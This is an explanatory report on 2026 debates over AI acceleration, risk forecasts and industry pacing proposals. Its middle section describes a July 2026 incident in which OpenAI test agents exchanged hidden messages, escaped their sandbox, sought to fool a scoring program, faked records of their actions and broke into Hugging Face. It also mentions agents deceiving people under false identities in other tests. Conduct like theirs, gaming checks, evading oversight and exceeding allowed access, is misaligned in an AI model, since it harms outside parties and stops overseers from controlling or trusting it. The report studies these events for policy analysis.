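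From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's help alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. By this estimate, progress was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. But both inputs are uncertain. If the true acceleration was 1.1-fold and AI's share was still 80%, the estimate falls to 1.08. If the acceleration was 1.9-fold but AI accounts for only half of the extra speed, it falls to 1.45.

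Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and that METR has close ties to the industry. Anthropic also redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying that it might help other companies. METR published the report two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and investors might pay more for a company whose product helps to improve itself. But the report led the AI Futures Project to demand a pause, which would be unlikely to help a share sale.

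The forecasters extended the trend in several ways. A straight line through recent progress gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration, gives February 2027. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

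Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. The group had published a longer plan for a verified deal between the US and China in July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a way to delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to solve alignment and spread power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Evidence that the acceleration had faded, or that something other than AI caused it, should move their forecast later. A lower estimate of AI's help did so in December 2025.

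### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into steps, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, so society has many chances to intervene after a company has developed it.

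They favour resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is resilient whichever model the attacker used. They oppose non-proliferation, meaning limits on who may have powerful AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, calls such limits brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience will end up taking harsher, less effective measures.

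Their weakest claim is that risks arise only at deployment. An AI agent that gets out of a test environment can do damage before anyone has bought it, as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed.

Their view of self-improvement has also become more cautious. In September 2025 they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework was correct unless and until there was some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues expect such a discontinuity in 2027.

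Narayanan did not think human-level AI was close when he commented in September 2026 on an Anthropic chart of how far AI had automated the company's work. The highest level of automation was still at 0%. He cited software as the precedent, since many companies now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to do any task that people can specify, while people do the hard-to-define work between tasks. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. They disagree with Narayanan about whether the last part of a researcher's job will be as easy to automate as the first.

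But Narayanan accepts that people could lose control if AI improved itself in a closed loop, with nobody overseeing it. He thinks this loop is a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely. People who fear an intelligence explosion could support the same rule.

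### What AI could do by the end of 2026

In late 2026 AI settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November a proof made with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, open since the late 1970s. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

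Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every line of a formal proof. Most of the tests behind METR's estimate also have clear goals and checkable answers. The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's release announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

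Businesses have moved more slowly. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. An example with invented numbers shows how this can fit with the rise in the index. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an attempt by AI costs $20, and checking the attempt takes $200 of a manager's time. A firm that tries AI first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, pays an average of $1,195 at a success rate of 2.5% and $807 at 41.3%. Trying AI first saves money only above a success rate of 22%, which is slightly more than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra achieve. A manager who correctly gave up on AI in 2025 may not have looked at it again.

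A job is also harder to automate than a project, because an employee gradually learns about customers, colleagues and past mistakes, while a freelancer receives a brief and hands over a file. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that weak learning abilities make today's models less productive.

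Slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden upheaval across the economy, but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI developers use AI for their research. They have adopted it quickly. Salvaggio notes that, by Anthropic's account, Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged into its software by May 2026.

### LeCun's comparison with jets

LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects AI to advance gradually in many fields, so he doesn't think any system will suddenly acquire superhuman powers and dominate humanity. He said that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety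 standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He thinks robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next. AMI Labs is betting on such a design, so he stands to gain commercially if language models prove limited.

He said that current AI, except in mathematics and software development, reproduces knowledge people already have. This exception matters because AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming. An AI that can do original work in both might speed up its own development without first understanding the physical world.

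The comparison with jets also supports more regulation than LeCun seems to want. Airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of jet until an aviation authority has certified it. His standards could therefore include compulsory tests and a power to block releases, even if he is right that progress is gradual. His forecast of gradual progress would be refuted if a model went from mediocre to superhuman in many fields between two releases. The rise from about 21% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index between two Anthropic models is fast, but not a jump of that kind.

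### Calls to ban superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They don't name a date for the arrival of superintelligence. They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, the systems end up with goals that nobody chose or can reliably read. They say a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone while pursuing them. They therefore want an international ban on developing superintelligence, backed by controls on the most powerful chips.

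To refute the book's main claim, researchers would probably have to show that they can give a system the goals they intend, and that those goals survive as it becomes far more intelligent. Experiments on weaker models can't fully show this, so the claim is hard to either refute or confirm.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a more conditional prohibition, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed the statement. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued for a treaty in June 2026. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, and Alex Sobel introduced one in the British Parliament. No government has enacted such a ban.

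Nobody can say in advance which training run would turn human-level AI into superintelligence, so a rule against the closed loop that Narayanan describes would be easier to define, though inspectors might have to work inside a company to enforce it. Countries are also racing each other, and a treaty would ease that race only if each side could check what the other was doing.

### What 272 experts expected

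For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take extra precautions, then assuming that companies and governments would take practical and cost-effective ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks the experts rated most severe.

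| Risk | No extra precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The five risks' average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their exact order means little. The experts thought practical precautions would cut the chance of competition causing a catastrophe by more than half, a larger proportional cut than for the first three risks in the table. But the survey did not specify any precautions, so the experts imagined different ones.

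Saeri and colleagues explain competitive pressure in much the same way as the race models: a developer that slows down bears the loss, while society gets most of the benefit. The experts gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that efforts by both could weaken together, because companies under competitive pressure are tempted to lobby governments for weaker rules.

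The percentages are probably too high. The panelists were AI risk specialists, who may have entered the field because they were worried, and only 163 of the 826 people in the invitation channels the team could track completed the survey. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters that kill around 800 million people. The Delphi threshold of $100 billion is low enough to include disasters that would not threaten humanity's survival. But the survey ended before most of the acceleration METR reported, which might have made some experts more worried.

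### Acting early or waiting

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

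In its simplest form, the choice is to act when

chance of harm × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rule costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 100 if the danger is real. The rule is then worth adopting if the danger has more than a 10% chance of being real. The participants disagree about the cost of the rule, the size of the loss it would avoid, and the probability that the danger is real.

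| | Chance of harm | Loss avoided by acting | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | High, perhaps from 2027 | Very large, if all the leading companies slow down | Worth paying |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence | Everyone's life | Small by comparison |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nobody has a sound basis for estimating it | Small, because limits on access are brittle | High if AI is a normal technology |
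| LeCun | Negligible for an AI takeover | Small, because engineers can make AI safe without a slowdown | Slower progress |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of AI risk aren't based on anything like an insurer's accident records, and averaging the opinions of 272 experts doesn't change that. But a government still has to decide whether to act, even if it declines to estimate the chance. If it does nothing in the example, it is acting as if the chance were below 10%.

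Governments may also be able to wait and learn. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case a rule costing 10 would prevent a loss of 100. Adopting the rule now avoids an expected loss of 20, for a net benefit of 10. Suppose also that a year of research will settle whether the danger is real, and that the rule would still prevent the loss then. A government that waits can adopt the rule only if the danger is real, so its expected net benefit is 20% of 90, or 18. Waiting is better, even though the expected benefit of acting now exceeds the cost.

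If the harm could be irreversible, waiting is worth only 18 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the danger proves real too late for the rule to help. Acting now is then better if *q* is above 44%.

A bad rule can be hard to reverse too. If lawmakers could never repeal the rule and it cost 25 in all, acting now would lose 5 on average, and waiting would be better whatever the value of *q*. But suppose the rule costs 10 in all, 2 of it in the first year, and expires after that year unless the danger proves real. Its expected cost is then 3.6, so acting now gains 16.4 on average, which is better than waiting if *q* is above about 9%. An expiry date can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence, provided lawmakers let the rule expire when they should.

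The example generously assumes that a year of research would settle the question. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Measures that produce better evidence are worth having whichever of these forecasts is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. Officials who wanted to know how fast AI is speeding up its own development would need the evidence behind METR's estimate, but Anthropic decided which parts of that evidence to withhold.

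## July 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to. Most earlier evidence that AI might evade human control came from experiments designed to look for it, but this attack hit a company that had no part in the test.

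### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives these dates:

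| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal service; staff rebuild it and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
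| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 and 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

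Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the hacking. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the codes, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

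The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets, a database and internal credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* adds that they used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

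OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model and paused some training of models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company now requires automated monitoring of similar tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

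### What the investigators could examine

Two of the three outside investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse some 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said the cuts left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also acknowledged that not wanting to deter companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their editing.

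Their evidence about what the agents did between 8 and 13 July is good, but it does not cover how training produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel relied on the companies' disclosures, METR's report and wider research, and did not inspect the original records again. It concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and made no recommendations.

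Bengio, the panel's co-chair, had warned of such dangers for years. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links are a reason to check the panel's judgements against the published records, which support both of its main findings.

### Other incidents

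Anthropic also disclosed incidents, milder than OpenAI's, in which agents got out of test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions across the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company in August.

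Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes two more cases. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and OpenAI seems to have known months before the public did. In the other case, agents created false human identities and used them to deceive people during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The institute later ran simulations in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that had played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack. The institute constructed the situations, so these rates do not measure how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use. Models can also behave differently if they recognise a test. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best in Gray Swan's cheating test, so the institute's result does not show that misbehaviour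 rises steadily with ability.

### Misaligned agents, weak walls or a careless company

Amodei thinks the agents were misaligned, and that the same misalignment in a more capable system could be catastrophic. In an October interview with Fortune, LeCun blamed badly sealed test environments. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, blame the company and its weak incentives to take security seriously.

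The records support the first half of Amodei's claim. Agents with a narrow goal gathered passwords and access that might be useful later, much as Omohundro had predicted his chess robot would. Attempts to find hidden files and test the system's limits became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and the training rewarded them. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined it. One stopped because it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after another agent posted "GO".

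Tucker and colleagues reasonably warn against treating such text as evidence of a humanlike mind. The case that the agents were misaligned depends on their actions, which conflicted with what OpenAI wanted, and not on what the text reveals about their inner workings.

The second half of Amodei's claim is a prediction. Some agents refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of an agent's actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people. The same behaviour would be more dangerous in more capable agents, but better training might make it rarer.

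Strong evidence also supports LeCun's explanation. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT models reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the main security lessons as old and only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

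But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents attack in 5% of runs without the safeguards and 0.05% with them. A company that runs 100,000 agents would still have 50 attackers, and those could recruit others. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the actual attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, but the agents got through by using previously unknown flaws. More capable agents will probably find more such flaws.

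The case against OpenAI is that its staff saw warning signs in late May and that it resumed testing in July without understanding them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. It also says the safeguards were missing because it wanted to measure what the models could do. This does not settle whether haste to beat competitors played a part. The incident at the UK institute, which has no AI product to sell, shows that such failures can happen without commercial pressure.

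Tucker and colleagues argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. Russell described his coffee robot in almost the same way. He called this a problem with the objective and they call it corporate misconduct, but it can be both.

Better evidence could show how much each explanation contributes:

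| Main cause | What would support it | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents | Agents at several companies keep attempting attacks in well-sealed tests, and more capable ones do so more often | Compulsory alignment tests, and speed limits while models fail them |
| Badly sealed tests | Attacks almost disappear once companies isolate and monitor their agents | Security standards and inspections |
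| A careless company | Internal records show managers skipping known precautions to save time | Liability and compulsory incident reports |

Counting only successful break-ins would not distinguish the first two explanations, because strong containment can stop a misaligned agent without changing what it tries to do. Companies would also have to report failed attempts. Testing the third explanation depends on emails and meeting notes that a court could obtain but METR had no mandate to seek.

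Liability would need to exceed the victim's losses. In a hypothetical example, monitoring every test delays a model by a week and costs the company $50 million. Without monitoring, there is a 10% chance of an attack that costs another company $5 million. The company would expect to pay only $0.5 million in ordinary damages, so it skips the monitoring. Monitoring would save it money only if it expected damages of more than $500 million per attack. The Hugging Face attack resembles the near misses for which Weil wants punitive damages.

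All three explanations weaken the case for leaving safety to a company's own judgement, since OpenAI had effective monitors and did not use them. A market optimist could answer that OpenAI then accepted costly delays without a law requiring them. But it did so only after the attack had harmed an outside company, and the damage from a first accident involving a more dangerous ability might be harder to repair.

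### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list. The organisers checked that signatories worked where they said they did.

In the letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control. They argue that society may therefore need a way to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow all the leading developers together. They ask the US government to support an international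 effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The employees' letter called only for the ability to slow down later, whereas the 2023 pause letter had demanded an immediate halt. No executive of a major developer signed the 2023 letter, but Amodei signed this one, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it.

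The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 331 from OpenAI, 192 from Google and 63 from Meta, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a rough count that evening based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. The letter therefore shows serious concern among senior researchers, but not what most employees thought. It was also not independent of the companies, as Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

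The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported three objections to the letter. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Critics suspected large companies of trying to keep out competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories' employers, "They could just stop."

Sinofsky has a point. OpenAI had already halted some training when it endorsed the letter, so competitive pressure does not make every unilateral pause impossible. But a pause to repair a company's own security is easier to justify to investors than an open-ended one, and it does not slow anyone else. In Gan's model, too, a laboratory that slows down alone does far less good than a common rule. The letter's claim is sound if it means that a company would lose a lot by slowing down alone and achieve little.

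Companies might also agree on a pace without waiting for the federal government. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three state safety laws asked them to do this immediately. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, had noted that competition law may restrict such agreements. A government could lift that restriction, but it would still need China's cooperation if Chinese developers were close behind.

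Huxiu quotes a critic who found the letter's timing convenient, because Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had just topped a ranking. The suspicion that the letter was meant to keep out competitors is hard to test because it proposes no specific rule, and Yandle's warning signs could be checked only against the details of a later law. Soares instead objected that the letter was too mild. He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed over whether it had a small or a large chance of collapsing.

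### Zuckerberg and Hassabis

Zuckerberg published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* on the same day as the employees' letter. He wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He wanted AI to empower individuals and thought safety should rest on a balance of power. He was puzzled that so many AI developers talked of doom, and he considered it dangerous to believe that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

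This is a good objection to a plan that would leave powerful AI with a few approved companies. It does not directly answer the letter, because a speed limit could apply to every leading developer without giving any of them exclusive access. It also barely addresses accidents. Wider access might give companies like Hugging Face better defences, but it would also multiply the places where someone could run agents carelessly. Zuckerberg's position suits Meta's business, though his chief scientist had signed the letter.

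The July article treats superintelligence as certain to arrive and discusses who will control it. Meta's longer August version, *The Future is for Everyone*, acknowledges that the challenges will probably be greater than any in living memory. But people would benefit little from access to a system that nobody could reliably control.

Hassabis had proposed a different arrangement on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the attack. He wanted a US-led international body that would review models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. A public authority would then make the decision, which addresses part of Zuckerberg's concern about private power. The proposal would not satisfy someone who fears governments more than companies, and China would have little reason to accept an American-led body unless it had a say in when to slow down.

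## September to December 2026: the companies ask for limits on themselves

In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow development if that became necessary. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing development had become necessary, and Altman agreed within hours. On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic began selling shares to the public, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for limits on the whole industry.

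### How Amodei came to favour a slowdown

Anthropic had earlier asked governments for much less. In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws such as SB 53, which would produce evidence for stricter rules later.

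By June he thought the evidence existed, mainly because the Mythos model had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. He proposed regulating the strongest models like aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He accepted that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

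Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown him how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

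His case for slowing down has five steps:

1. Developers need time to align and secure their models.
2. AI's abilities are now improving so quickly that this work may not keep up.
3. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal about these dangers by studying them.
4. If researchers had an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, and used it well, they could greatly reduce the risk.
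5. If companies slow down together, none of them has to give up its commercial position.

The third step is his reason for rejecting the pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so he thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

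This is a good point about laboratory research, but a pause had other purposes too. Amodei counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too. The 2023 letter also asked for shared safety rules and outside auditors, which the companies still lacked three years later. Amodei's reasoning implies that the best moment to slow down is shortly before models become dangerous, when researchers can learn the most from them, but a company that waits for that moment has to recognise it in time.

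### Three steps and five principles

The September essay set out a plan whose steps need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in their way.
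3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan starts with evaluators because a company can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can see what the rival is doing internally. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the same condition.

In November Amodei proposed turning these ideas into a federal law with five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

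- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test each frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them.
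- **A speed limit.** A company waits before it uses a new model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing.** On this point Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

He also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, through a defined administrative process. In June he asked only for power over releases. The change follows from his new concern about self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor, or escape, before any customer uses it.

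### How the waiting period would work

Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He does not object to companies using AI to write code and filter data, as they already do. Under his proposal, a model with significantly greater abilities could not help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

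Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the next model would be delayed by less than the full wait. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the next model takes 120 days to develop with the previous model's help. The table shows how long development takes if researchers switch to the new model as soon as the rule allows.

| Effect of the new model on research | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
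|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, provided work on the next model lasts at least as long as the wait. A 60-day wait delays the next model by only 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, but makes development take more than five times as long if the new model multiplies that speed by ten. The rule therefore has a large effect on the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears and only a modest effect on ordinary progress.

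The rule would be hard to enforce. A company could improve its models in small steps and say that no model was significantly more capable than the last. It could also use a new model for safety research that also made later models more capable. An embedded evaluator might notice either practice, but only with access to the company's research records.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with a wide margin of error, and are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the idea is promising but wants a longer wait.

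### Whether good practice spreads

The law would reinforce the race to the top that Amodei has tried to start since he co-founded Anthropic. The company uses recruitment to put pressure on rivals, publishes safety techniques for them to copy, and tells the public about the risks, which should lead to better oversight. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to organise it. He admits that although a company has most influence on its rivals when it is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

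The history of the companies' safety frameworks suggests that bad practice can spread too. Google and OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, but also in adding exceptions that apply when rivals are less careful. The order of events doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. But if its good example influences others as Amodei describes, its retreats probably do too, to some extent.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. The safety gains don't make up for this if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate". He also worries that some applicants may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

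Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. VandeHei and Allen quote his November essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly its capabilities grow. Bloomberg reported that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed common caps on capability, which developers would promise not to exceed until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet specific milestones. He warned that AI might begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027. Altman called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

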